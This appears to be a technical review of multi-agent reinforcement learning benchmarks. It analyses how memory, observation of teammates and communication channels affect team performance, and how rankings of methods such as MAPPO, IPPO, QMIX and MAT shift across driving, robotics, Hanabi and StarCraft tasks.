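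The estimator compares moments when an agent's observations were similar, because joint angles and speeds vary continuously and observations are almost never identical. This comparison loses some of the agent's own information, which a teammate's data can partly recover. In the ant, the joints belong to one body, so one leg's angles help predict the next leg's.

The shuffled baseline does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between an agent's action and its own observation. Real data can then score higher than shuffled data just because agents respond to what they observe. A better baseline would resample each action from the agent's own policy, given the same history. This would preserve the link, and any remaining excess over the baseline would be due to chance.

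So a positive estimate shows that the agents' experiences are related in a way that helps this estimator predict an action, not that the agent needs something only its teammate knows. The rise in Overcooked may still reflect a real change in the game, since the highest estimates are 0.10 to 0.12 in OvercookedV2's six new kitchens and 0.08 or less in the five original ones. But the percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the audit took the highest value from two training set-ups on the original game and four on OvercookedV2, which gave the newer game more chances to pass.

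Hanabi is the strongest evidence against the measure. Each player has exactly the information that the other lacks, but private information flow was not detected. Directed action information was detected, as in the door example, because a clue is a teammate's past action.

Action–action coupling has a similar problem for reactive policies, because their simultaneous actions are independent given both observations. For recurrent policies it can be genuinely positive, because both agents' memories may contain information about the same earlier event.

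None of this affects the finding that memory helped in 16 scenarios. All 37 scenarios met the condition that history–action relevance be above its baseline, so the finding depends only on returns.

A more direct way to measure the value of a teammate's information would be to give it to the agents and see whether their return rises. Any increase would correspond to the second difference in the inequality above, between histories and the full state, and the memory gap corresponds to the first.

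### Agents that succeed by convention

Tessera and colleagues (2025) show how a team can do well without any observations. In their Prediction Game, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts the other agents' actions. Each agent observes what its two neighbours did at the previous step, and all four earn reward for correct predictions. Some teams were blind, receiving no observations, not even the time step or their own past actions. The table gives average scores over ten seeds.

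| Team | Recurrent | Reactive | Recurrent, blind | Reactive, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents that trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two of them replaced by agents with fixed rules | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind teams scored almost as well as the others because they had settled on conventions. If every agent sticks to a pattern, its teammates can learn it in training and don't need to observe anything. The conventions failed when two agents followed different rules. The agents that could observe did no better in that test, so they had relied on conventions too. Something similar may have happened at MetaDrive's tollgate, where cars trained with IPPO did much worse among rule-following cars.

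Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions, starting from a random point in each episode, so the agents could not predict them with a fixed convention. The recurrent agents learned to recognise the cycle and did well, the reactive agents did worse, and the blind ones failed. The researchers argue that the networks can use history and that the fault lies with the benchmarks, which don't require it. The experiment supports this for a very small game. In Hanabi, working out what a clue implies is much harder than recognising a cycle, so a network that can do one may still fail at the other.

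Blind agents trained in MaBrax still earned non-trivial returns on some of the robots. Reactive policies did better there than recurrent ones. The paper's explanation is that, in walking, an agent needs little more than a joint's current angle and speed to choose the next torque.

The paper's figures support its claim that SMACv2-style agents depend much less on observations than Hanabi agents do, but not its similar claim about memory. For observations, the figures are 22% of the theoretical maximum in SMACv2 and 69% in Hanabi. For memory, they are 33% and 32%. The memory figures are also hard to interpret, because a recurrent network's internal state contains the current observation too. The 2026 audit fixed this by conditioning on the observation.

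### Hiding the other cars in a parking lot

The audit did not cover the robotics simulators, and neither the four-simulator study nor *JaxRobotarium* compares recurrent with reactive policies, so how much memory helps in those tasks is unknown. There is some evidence on the value of observing teammates.

Lee and colleagues tested this in MetaDrive's parking lot with five cars by reducing the number of other cars that each car could detect, down to none. The results are learning curves, so the cars seem to have trained under each restriction rather than losing their sensors afterwards. With normal sensing, cars trained with Im-IWoL, the variant that uses no messages while driving, succeeded 64% of the time. Their success rate stayed at about 50% or higher even when they could not detect any other car. The success rates of MAT and CommFormer fell roughly twice as much.

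Observing other cars matters in this task, but less than one might expect. About half of the cars parked using only their own speed, lane position and route. They may have learned conventions, such as approaching along a certain path, that kept them apart. It would help to know how they did among unfamiliar drivers, because conventions failed in that setting in the Prediction Game.

MAT's losses are interesting because it acts on the observations of all the cars, so a car that can't detect its neighbours still has access to what they observe. However, those observations describe each car's own steering, speed, distance to the lane boundaries and route. They don't include its position relative to the other cars, so pooling them is a poor substitute for sensing neighbours.

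### Does limited hidden information explain IPPO's results?

In *JaxRobotarium*, IPPO did at least as well as MAPPO, even though MAPPO's value function receives more information during training. Jain and colleagues suggest this is because the robots have little information hidden from them in most of the tasks. Robots can generally observe their neighbours' positions, so IPPO's value function receives much of the information that MAPPO's does.

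Hidden information could matter here by making a robot's actions look better or worse than they are. Suppose two situations look the same to a robot, but the team goes on to earn 10 in one and 2 in the other. If they are equally common, IPPO's value function can at best predict the average, 6, so whatever the robot does seems 4 better or 4 worse than expected. MAPPO's value function can distinguish the situations, which removes that noise. If the robot can also tell them apart, MAPPO loses its advantage.

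The argument explains why the two methods might tie, but IPPO had the higher average simulated reward in six of the eight tasks and tied in the other two. In Foraging, where the robots observe one another, the items and everyone's skill levels, IPPO earned 7.1 and MAPPO 0.3, a larger gap than unneeded information should cause.

Differences in training settings are a plausible cause. Jain and colleagues took tuned settings from an existing library, which gave MAPPO a learning rate four times as high as IPPO's. They also chose the network size for each method and task from a single training run. The two methods therefore differed in more than the input to their value functions.

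Navigation cannot settle whether this explanation is right, because the information it hides is of little use to the robots. Each robot observes only its own position and the direction and distance of its goal. It has little need to know where its neighbours are, since it has its own goal and the safety filter prevents collisions. MAPPO should have an advantage if hidden neighbours matter, but its average reward was −13.7 against IPPO's −12.7, and both brought the robots to their goals in essentially every episode. In the four-simulator study's version of Navigation, MAT acts on every robot's observations and MAPPO on one robot's, and their rewards were almost equal, at −4.2 and −4.1.

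In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues ran both methods in 32 scenarios. MAPPO had the higher median return in 29 of them, although some of the differences were tiny. Its lead was large in MaBrax, where each agent observes only nearby joints. This fits the explanation that a value function with more information helps when agents observe little. Hanabi does not fit this explanation, because IPPO scored 1.3 points more there even though players lack crucial information. The amount of hidden information probably affects the choice between the two methods, but it does not predict which will perform better on its own.

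### What a warehouse robot has to remember

Some Robotarium tasks may be less observable than they seem. In the warehouse task, as Jain and colleagues describe it, a robot observes its own type and the positions of all the robots, but not whether it is carrying a package. Halfway across the arena, it would have to remember whether it is on its way to collect a package or deliver one.

This could be where MAPPO failed. A team earns 1 for each package loaded and 3 for each one delivered. MAPPO's four robots averaged a reward of 3.9 with no deliveries, close to the 4 they would earn if each loaded one package and never delivered it. They may not have learned to keep track of their load, or they may never have discovered that delivery is rewarded.

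A reactive team might still complete the task by driving in a loop, with one lane towards the packages and another back. The lane would then replace memory, as the clock may have done in StarCraft. All the policies in *JaxRobotarium* were recurrent, so training a reactive version would be a simple test of whether the task requires memory.

Two versions of the Material Transport task hide different information from the robots. In *JaxRobotarium*, a robot observes its teammates' positions and the material left in each zone but, according to the paper's description, not its own load, so it must remember what it is carrying. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, a robot observes its own load and the remaining material but not its teammates, so the robots must divide the work without knowing where the others are.

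## Communication: which tasks need messages

When an agent lacks information, a teammate may be able to supply it in a message. This helps only if the teammate has the information and the receiver would act differently because of it. Let $J^*_{\text{msg}}$ be the highest return a team can reach when its agents can send messages over a given channel. The value of the channel is

$$V = J^*_{\text{msg}} - J^*_{\text{hist}},$$

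where $J^*_{\text{hist}}$ is again the highest return for agents that have only their own histories. The value is never negative, because a team can always ignore its messages. It is also never more than $J^*_{\text{full}} - J^*_{\text{hist}}$, the gain from showing every agent the full state.

### A speaker and a listener

In the particle task Speaker-Listener, the speaker sees which landmark is the goal but cannot move. The listener has to go to that landmark without seeing which one it is. Suppose there are three equally likely landmarks and the listener has time to try only one. Without messages, it succeeds a third of the time on average, whatever its policy. Letting the speaker send one of three symbols can raise the success rate to 100%.

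Identifying one of three equally likely landmarks takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and capacity beyond that doesn't help. With only one bit, the speaker could send 0 for the first landmark and 1 for either of the others. The listener would then always be right about the first and right half the time about the others, for a success rate of 2/3.

Trained agents can use far more bits than they need. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning what to say and how precisely*, trained a speaker and a listener on a grid with six possible goals. The most common goal came up in 51.5% of episodes and the rarest in 0.3%, so naming the goal takes only 1.81 bits on average. With a penalty on long messages during training, the pair learned to succeed every time with messages that averaged 4.75 bits, from 0.25 bits for the most common goal to 16 for the rarest. This comparison understates the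 excess, because 4.75 bits is the average for one time step, while the goal stays the same for the whole episode. With lighter penalties, the speaker sent 90 to 110 bits per episode.

With a heavier penalty, messages shrank to a few bits per episode and success fell to 55%. A listener that received no messages and always went to the most common goal would succeed 51.5% of the time, so messages this short helped very little.

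### When actions or observations carry the information

Hanabi has no separate message channel, but players can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or number. Each hint also uses one of a limited number of tokens, so players must weigh informing a teammate against playing or discarding a card. A free channel would help players a lot, but it would remove most of the game's difficulty, because they could tell each other their cards.

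Wittner (2026) surveys 29 papers in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and calls signalling through actions "implicit communication", comparing it to ants leaving scent trails. Implicit communication needs no message channel, but the receiver may not be able to tell a signal from an ordinary move, and the most informative action may not be the best one for the task.

In other tasks, agents can observe most of what a teammate would tell them. Kapoor and colleagues left out the StarCraft battles for this reason, noting that agents can win many of them without messages. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) also suggests that messages may matter less on some StarCraft maps, but reports that they have a strong effect in a tree-chopping game and a traffic junction.

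Some researchers instead pick StarCraft maps where messages should matter. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four such maps. On one of them, 1o_10b_vs_1r, a flying scout can find an enemy that ten other units have to destroy. Without a message from the scout, the ten units have to search for the enemy themselves.

### What messages could add in the robotics simulators

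The table shows what agents observe about each other in the four-simulator study, and what a message could add.

| Task | What an agent observes about its teammates | What a message could add |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Positions and velocities of nearby cars | Where another car is going |
| Robotarium, Navigation | Nothing | Teammates' positions and goals |
| Robotarium, Material Transport | Only how much material is left in each zone | Teammates' positions, loads and plans |
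| MQE, quadrupeds | Position and orientation | Which robot will go first |
| Bi-DexHands | Only their effect on the object | How firmly the other hand is gripping |

Lee and colleagues' results do not support their claim that the Robotarium tasks test coordination through communication alone. The robots have no cameras or laser scanners, so messages should matter most in these tasks. But in Navigation, MAPPO, which sends no messages, scored −4.1, while the two older methods that do send them, MAGIC and CommFormer, scored −4.2 and −4.0. These differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, and the robots had a perfect safety score under all three methods.

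This is probably because a robot driving to its own goal rarely needs to know where the others are, so messages add little.

In Material Transport, MAPPO, which sends no messages, scored 2.7 and left less material behind than MAGIC and CommFormer, which do send messages and scored 2.6 and 1.2. Knowing each other's plans could help the robots divide the work, but they may need messages less than expected because the amount left in each zone already shows where their teammates have been working.

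These scores do not prove that the channel is worthless. Its value depends on how well the best possible teams would perform, and MAGIC and CommFormer may not have learned to use their messages in such short training. But Navigation cannot be a good test of communication if robots do as well without messages as with them.

The study's best evidence that messages help comes from crowded traffic. With four cars at MetaDrive's junction, MAPPO and MAGIC both succeeded about 99% of the time. With 48 cars, MAGIC succeeded 75.0% of the time and MAPPO only 33.5%. The results varied widely between runs, and the two methods differ in more than their messages. Still, knowing what other drivers intend plausibly matters more on a busy road.

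### Messages only during training

The study's own method allows a closer comparison because one variant (Ex-IWoL) sends messages while acting and the other (Im-IWoL) uses them only in training. Lee and colleagues report that the message-free variant came first on seven of the ten tasks and the message-sending variant on the other three. The table gives both variants' average rewards.

| Simulator | Messages while acting | Messages only in training |
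|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 640.0 | 729.4 |
| Robotarium | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| MQE, quadrupeds | 1,665.1 | 2,515.9 |
| Bi-DexHands | 374.5 | 386.8 |

The seven-to-three count is weak evidence, because two equally good methods would split ten tasks at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The count also depends on the measure used. In Material Transport, the message-free variant earned more reward, but the message-sending variant left less material behind. The large gap on the quadruped tasks is stronger evidence.

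A communication channel cannot lower the best possible return, so the message-free variant's lead must come from how the two variants are built or trained. Lee and colleagues think the lead comes from what the agents learn about the world rather than from more efficient communication. In the message-free variant, training pushes each agent's compressed vector to predict both the hidden state and the messages that agents exchange during training. The message-sending variant has no separate vector, so its messages also have to serve as its description of the world.

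Some evidence supports this explanation. Training MAGIC and CommFormer to predict the hidden state improved their results on most of the tasks tested. Removing either kind of prediction from the message-free variant sharply reduced rewards in the driving and quadruped tests.

A second possibility is that the agents learn in training much of what messages would tell them. If cars coming from the left always give way, a car can learn this and does not need a message each time. This works only for regular behaviour. In the speaker-listener example, the goal is random and nothing the listener observes depends on it, so a listener without messages cannot do better than one in three, however long it trains. Where the message-free variant does well, there is probably little hidden information that is both unpredictable and essential to the task.

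Messages may also make learning harder, because their meaning keeps changing while the agents learn and receivers have to keep adapting. With longer training, the message-sending variant might catch up. At the junction with 48 cars it was already ahead, with 91.0% success compared with 86.6%, though with four cars the two variants performed almost equally.

A cleaner test would keep the message-free variant exactly as it is and add messages as an extra input to its policy.

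Lee and colleagues also compared their message-free variant with agents that signal through their actions, as players do in Hanabi. For these agents they adapted ICP, a method in which certain actions double as messages. The best version of ICP succeeded 35.6% of the time in the parking lot, against 63.7% for the message-free variant, and 52.5% of the time on the door task, against 95.0%. ICP was designed for games in which every player observes every action exactly, so these results are weak evidence of how well robots could signal with a method built for them.

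### Coarse and corrupted messages at a traffic junction

Lee and colleagues used a traffic junction task, separate from MetaDrive, to show that messages can be fragile. Up to ten cars follow fixed routes on a 14-by-14 grid, and each chooses at every step whether to move or wait. A car observes only its own route, so it depends on messages to know about the others. An episode lasts 40 steps and fails if any cars collide.

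With normal messages, the cars succeeded almost every time. Reducing each number in a message from 32 bits to 8 or 2 bits lowered performance by about 10 to 30%. A 2-bit number can take only four values, so if it gave a car's column on the grid, the receiver would know only that the car was somewhere in a band of three or four columns. In a second test, an attacker replaced every message with random numbers, and performance fell by about 60%.

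Lee and colleagues take these results as a reason to avoid messages during execution. But the experiment made its changes only after training, so it shows how much these particular cars relied on precise messages. Cars trained with 2-bit messages could have learned a code suited to that limit. Kapoor and colleagues trained agents to choose the precision of their messages, and cut the number of bits by a factor of ten or more, usually without losing performance.

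Random messages can also be worse than none, because the receiver acts on false information. The 60% drop therefore doesn't measure the value of the channel. Measuring that would require a comparison with cars trained without messages from the start. Those cars would probably do badly here because they could not detect each other. Allowing messages only during training would not help, since a car cannot learn in advance where the others will be in a new episode.

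Other papers use the same name for different tasks. In Kapoor and colleagues' traffic junction, each car sees a small area around itself, so it has some warning of a collision. In the version used in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026), cars cannot see each other. Communication should help more in the second version, so the effects of messages in the two papers are not directly comparable.

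### Measuring bandwidth, delay and loss

Several recent studies limit the channel during training as well as testing, which makes them more informative than degrading messages afterwards.

| Study | Tasks | What it limits or measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canesse and colleagues | Traffic junction, predator-prey, navigation, coloured shapes | Numbers sent per step | Rounding, delay, loss |
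| Kapoor and colleagues | Traffic junction, predator-prey, football | Bits sent per episode | Delay, loss |
| Gao and colleagues | Particle tasks, StarCraft maps | Delays of one to five steps | Bandwidth, loss |

Canesse and colleagues set a single budget $\beta$ for each agent:

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of the team that receives a message, $k$ is the number of rounds of messages per step, and $d$ is the number of values in a message. Sending 64 numbers to half the team once uses a budget of 32, and so does sending 16 numbers to everyone twice. This allows a fair comparison between methods that save bandwidth in different ways.

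The researchers also point out that some earlier designs use the same vector for the message and for choosing actions. Shrinking the message then also leaves the agent with less information about its own situation, so a drop in performance may have little to do with communication. Their method, SLIM, separates these two uses. It lost little performance as they reduced the message budget from 64 numbers to one, while most of the other methods lost much more.

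Even a single 32-bit number can carry about 20 times the 1.58 bits needed to pick one of three goals in the speaker-listener example. So this test measures whether a network can learn to use short messages more than whether the necessary information fits into them. Counting bits, as Kapoor and colleagues do, is closer to measuring what the task needs.

Delay matters most when the information goes out of date. A speaker's message about a fixed goal is still correct five steps later, but a message about a moving car may not be. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, score each message by

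$$c = V^g - \lambda V^c.$$

Here $V^g$ is the expected return with the message minus the expected return without it, and $V^c$ measures how differently the receiver would act if the message were up to date. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to lateness.

They tested their method with four patterns of random delay, and the effect depended heavily on the task. On the StarCraft map with the scout, the method's win rate fell from 92.2% under the mildest delays to 73.4% under the harshest, while the best competing method's fell from 66.4% to 44.5%. In a navigation task, the new method's reward barely changed, from −1.70 to −1.89.

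Gao and colleagues' $V^g$ compares a team that uses a message with the same kind of team when the message is blocked. It helps agents decide whom to listen to, but it doesn't measure the value of having a channel, because a team trained without messages might find another way to do the task. Their main results compare only methods that communicate, as do those of Canesse and colleagues, who describe communication as essential in their tasks. One of those tasks, in which robots drive to their own goals without observing each other, closely resembles the Robotarium task in which messages made no difference.

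*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) points out that much of the research on limited communication studies bandwidth rather than interference, delay and lost messages, which are more common in practice. Wittner also finds that delay has received little study, and calls for standard benchmarks that measure the performance of the whole communication system. In *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025), Dolan and colleagues use simulated satellites that can exchange messages only occasionally to measure how often agents need to communicate.

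The standard tasks may be too simple to show much further progress. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) reports over 99% success at a traffic junction, and SLIM reached 99.3% on an easy version. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that grid worlds and traffic junctions miss much of the complexity of real systems. None of these studies tested its limits on MetaDrive, the Robotarium or Bi-DexHands. Broad comparisons of cooperative methods don't necessarily fill the gap. For example, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) assumes that agents have no message channel.

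### What a test of communication needs

A task that isolates communication must give one agent information that another needs. The information has to change unpredictably between episodes, so that agents cannot memorize it during training instead of communicating it. The receiver must also be unable to work it out from its own observations or its teammates' movements.

The essential comparison is between a team that trains with messages and one that trains without them, given the same training budget and the same extra information during training. A third team that shares all its observations would show how much there is to gain. If the first two teams score the same and the third does much better, the messages aren't carrying useful information. If all three score the same, the task probably doesn't need messages.

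Teams compared with and without messages also need the same kind of memory. In the Speaker-Listener task, Tessera and colleagues found that recurrent MAPPO policies scored 14.8 points more than reactive ones, the largest gap among their three particle tasks. Comparing recurrent agents that have messages with reactive agents that don't would therefore mix the effects of memory and communication.

Kapoor and colleagues also recommend giving most of the reward at the end of an episode, so that agents cannot succeed just by following intermediate rewards. But late rewards make any good behaviour harder to discover, so a team may fail for reasons unrelated to communication. Comparing the team with one that cannot send messages is a better safeguard, because both teams face the same rewards.

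The Robotarium already has tasks that come closer to these requirements than the two in the four-simulator study. In Discovery and Arctic Transport, some robots have information that others need, although a robot may be able to get it by watching where its teammates go. A small change to Navigation could also make messages necessary. In Lee and colleagues' version, the robots cannot observe each other, so if researchers told each robot a teammate's goal instead of its own, it would need a message to learn its own goal. With four equally likely goals and time to try only one, a robot would choose correctly a quarter of the time without messages and every time with a two-bit message.

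## How the ranking of methods changes between simulators

The method that did best on existing benchmarks is a good choice for a new robot team only if methods rank in much the same order across benchmarks. The four-simulator study, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) also released as *Learning to Interact in World Latent for Team Coordination*, allows a direct check because it tested the same four older methods in every simulator.

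### Three tasks, three winners

The table covers one task each from driving, wheeled robots and robot hands. Each cell gives the average over four seeds, the reported spread and the method's rank. For Material Transport, lower is better.

| Method | MetaDrive junction, success | Robotarium, material left over | Bottle cap, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 97.7 ± 2.3% (1st) | 18.3 ± 7.9 (2nd) | 17.5 ± 20.6% (3rd) |
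| MAGIC | 96.3 ± 2.3% (2nd) | 28.6 ± 18.4 (4th) | 42.5 ± 20.6% (2nd) |
| MAT | 84.2 ± 29.5% (3rd) | 12.4 ± 10.8 (1st) | 7.5 ± 9.6% (4th) |
| CommFormer | 12.4 ± 10.3% (4th) | 27.4 ± 11.0 (3rd) | 50.0 ± 12.9% (1st) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is exactly reversed, and near 0 if the rankings have nothing to do with each other. For $n$ methods without ties,

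$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. CommFormer comes fourth at the junction and first on the bottle, so its $d$ is 3 and it adds 9 to the sum. With four methods, the denominator is 4 × 15 = 60.

| Rankings compared | MAPPO | MAGIC | MAT | CommFormer | Sum of $d^2$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving and Robotarium | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 − 60/60 = 0 |
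| Driving and hands | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 1 − 84/60 = −0.4 |
| Robotarium and hands | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 1 − 108/60 = −0.8 |

On these figures, a good result in one simulator tells a researcher nothing useful about the next.

### How much four methods and four seeds can establish

With only four methods, the correlations mean little by themselves. Four of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would disagree at least that strongly one time in six. The −0.8 is therefore poor evidence that methods suited to wheeled robots work badly on hand tasks.

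A more serious possibility is that the methods have the same true order everywhere and that chance differences between seeds scrambled it. The spreads help here, once it is clear what they are. The study's caption describes them as two standard deviations, but they look like one. Lee and colleagues recorded each seed's success on the hand tasks as a multiple of 10%, and the only four scores that fit MAT's 7.5 ± 9.6 are 0, 0, 10 and 20, with 9.6 as a single standard deviation. (CommFormer's 50.0 ± 12.9 fits no four such scores on either reading. Scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 would give that spread with an average of 55, which would leave the ranks unchanged.)

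If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two methods' standard deviations over four seeds, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/4}$. With so few seeds, a difference has to be about 2.5 to 3 standard errors before we can be reasonably confident that it isn't due to chance. The table applies this test to MAT and CommFormer.

| Task | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
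|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | MAT ahead by 71.8 points | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Material Transport | MAT ahead by 15.0 units | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Bottle cap | CommFormer ahead by 42.5 points | 8.0 | 5.3 |

MAT beats CommFormer at the junction but loses to it on the bottle task, and this reversal is probably real. Much of the other variation in ranking could be luck. In Material Transport, no two of the four methods differ clearly. At the junction, MAPPO and MAGIC are 1.4 points apart and both close to 100%. If those two swapped places, the correlation between the driving and Robotarium rankings would drop from 0 to −0.4.

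The result also depends on the choice of measure and tasks. When the methods are ranked by reward instead of success, MAPPO falls from first to third at the junction, and the correlation between the junction and Material Transport rises to 0.4. Rankings can differ as much between two tasks in the same simulator as between two simulators. The reward rankings of the four methods at MetaDrive's junction and in its parking lot have a correlation of 0. Success at two of the three hand tasks, opening the door and opening the bottle, is much more closely correlated, at 0.8.

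### Why averaging raw rewards misleads

Lee and colleagues also report each method's average reward per simulator, which can rank methods differently from success rates on individual tasks. On the quadruped tasks, MAT's average reward is higher than MAGIC's (1,053.9 compared with 658.4), but MAGIC succeeded more often at the gate (57% compared with 24%) and on the seesaw (3.6% compared with 1.7%). MAT succeeded more often only at herding sheep (17% compared with 0%).

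MAT's lead comes from the large scale of the herding reward, which makes up 90% of MAT's total. Averaging raw rewards gives the most weight to the task with the largest rewards, even if a method never succeeds at it. MAPPO earned 1,357.5 on the herding task without a single success, and 191.6 on the gate task, where it succeeded 22% of the time.

A common remedy is to rescale each task before averaging. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2021), used

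$$\text{norm}(G_a) = \frac{G_a - \min G}{\max G - \min G},$$

where $G_a$ is method $a$'s return on a task and the minimum and maximum are over all the methods compared. The worst method scores 0 on that task and the best scores 1. This gives tasks equal weight, but each method's score now depends on which others are in the comparison. Applying the formula to the quadruped rewards gives the following.

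| Average over the three quadruped tasks | MAT | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1,053.9 | 658.4 |
| Rescaled among the four older methods | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Rescaled among all six methods | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Adding the study's two new methods moves MAGIC ahead of MAT in the ranking, although the results for MAGIC and MAT haven't changed. The new methods did so well at herding that MAT's advantage over MAGIC on that task shrank to a third of the scale. Because adding methods can change the ranking in this way, it is safer to report each task separately.

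### When the new method wins everywhere

The order of the older methods changes, but the two variants of IWoL, the study's own method, earn the two highest rewards on all ten tasks. They mostly have the two highest success rates as well, but MAPPO beats the message-free variant at the junction (97.7% to 97.1%), and MAT beats the message-sending variant in the parking lot (55.3% to 54.1%).

Luck cannot explain this record, because if all six methods were equally good, two particular ones would take the top two places on a given task one time in 15, and almost never on ten independent tasks. The older methods kept many of their original settings, which could explain part of it. New methods nearly always lead in the paper that introduces them. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results than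 earlier methods across three sets of tasks: StarCraft-style battles, the particle tasks and VMAS, which simulates simple robots moving in a plane.

A comparison that changes only one thing is more informative. Lee and colleagues added IWoL to MADDPG, an older method designed for continuous actions, and its average reward rose from 414 to 506 at the junction and from 311 to 459 in the parking lot. If these runs also used four seeds, the increases are only 0.9 and 1.8 standard errors. The study is decent evidence that IWoL is worth trying, but not that it would still come first if a group with no stake in the result did the tuning.

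### Nine methods on 25 tasks

Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine existing learning methods and proposed none of their own. They ran each method with five seeds on two simple matrix games, four particle tasks, five StarCraft maps, seven Level-Based Foraging tasks and three tasks in RWARE, a grid-world warehouse. They tuned every method on one task per environment and used those settings for that environment's other tasks. They gave methods that cannot reuse old experience, such as MAPPO, ten times as many training steps as those that can, such as QMIX.

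The table gives returns for four of the methods. Like MAPPO, MAA2C has a value function that receives the full state, but MAA2C can update only once on each batch of data.

| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | MAA2C | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle chase (Tag) | 19.4 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 31.2 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 10.4 | 18.4 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
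| RWARE, tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 31.8 | 49.4 | 32.5 | 0.3 |

QMIX is the best method on some of the field's standard tasks and performs very poorly on others. On the three largest foraging grids, neither QMIX nor its simpler relative VDN scored above 0.38, while the best method on each grid scored at least 0.89. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that QMIX and VDN match or beat all other methods on most tasks outside RWARE, which is too generous for foraging. MAPPO was the safest choice overall, with high returns on nearly every task.

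### Eleven methods beyond StarCraft and football

By 2025, papers had reported leading results for many newer methods, mostly on StarCraft battles and a football simulator. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* tested whether these methods also do well on tasks without an opposing team. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues trained 11 methods with five seeds each on foraging, RWARE, Overcooked, the particle task Spread, three games that agents play from images, and Pressure Plate, where agents open a series of rooms by standing on plates. Every method got the same number of training steps on a given task.

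The next table gives average returns, where higher is better. QPLEX is similar to QMIX but more flexible, and CDS builds on QPLEX by rewarding agents for behaving differently from each other. MAT-DEC is a decentralised version of MAT.

| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | CDS | MAA2C | MAPPO | MAT-DEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 30×30, 7 agents | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| RWARE, tiny, 4 robots, hard | 0.0 | 11.7 | 27.4 | 6.9 | 17.1 | 27.9 |
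| Cooperative Pong | 199.6 | 197.8 | 197.1 | −0.3 | 13.2 | 200.0 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 300.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 487.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −3,462 | −5,184 | −8,068 | −547 | −494 | −2,931 |

Three methods that add rewards for exploring (EOI, EMC and MASER) mostly did worse than older ones, despite their strong results in StarCraft or football. MASER never scored above 0.02 in foraging or RWARE, though it came first in Pressure Plate with four agents. A new method's results in its own paper may therefore not hold in other simulators.

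Papadopoulos and colleagues name QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS as the most consistent methods, but CDS scored zero on six of the seven foraging tasks. Methods trained for the same number of steps can also take very different amounts of time. CDS beat MAPPO in the table's RWARE task, but its RWARE runs took an average of 74 hours, compared with 12 for MAPPO.

On some tasks, the scores are too close together to rank the methods. In one Overcooked kitchen, Coordination Ring, no method averaged more than 0.13. In Pistonball, where agents move a ball by raising and lowering pistons, the top four methods all scored between 990 and 992.

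The two comparisons disagree less about QMIX and its relatives than their conclusions suggest. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded in 2021 that these methods need frequent rewards, while Papadopoulos and colleagues report cases where the methods learned from rare ones. But QMIX failed in RWARE in both studies. The method that succeeded there was QPLEX, which the 2021 study did not test, and its results were uneven, at 11.7 ± 10.8. In foraging, QMIX did well on small grids and badly on large ones in both studies.

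The 2025 results also make it less likely that QMIX failed in RWARE only because it trained for too few steps. In 2021, QMIX trained for 4 million steps and MAPPO for 40 million. In 2025, both trained for 40 million, and QMIX still scored about zero, though on harder versions of the task.

### Explanations and the evidence for them

The most convincing explanation for the changes in ranking is that tasks differ in how hard it is to find the right behaviour through exploration. In RWARE, a robot gets no reward until it has found a requested shelf and delivered it. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that this leaves methods that learn the value of actions with almost nothing to learn from.

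On the quadruped gate task, MAT's success rate was 23.5 ± 43.0%, which is what one run near 88% and three near 2% would give. MAPPO's 21.7 ± 34.9% also suggests one good run among failures. Such averages mostly reflect how many of the four runs found the solution, so one lucky seed can move a method up a place or two in the ranking.

The best evidence that team size affects how methods compare comes from two pairs of runs in RWARE's tiny warehouse that differ in little besides the number of robots. With two robots, IPPO scored 20.2 and MAPPO 21.2; with four, they scored 31.8 and 49.4. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that two robots rarely block each other in the narrow passages but four often do, so MAPPO's value function, which uses information from the whole team, becomes more useful.

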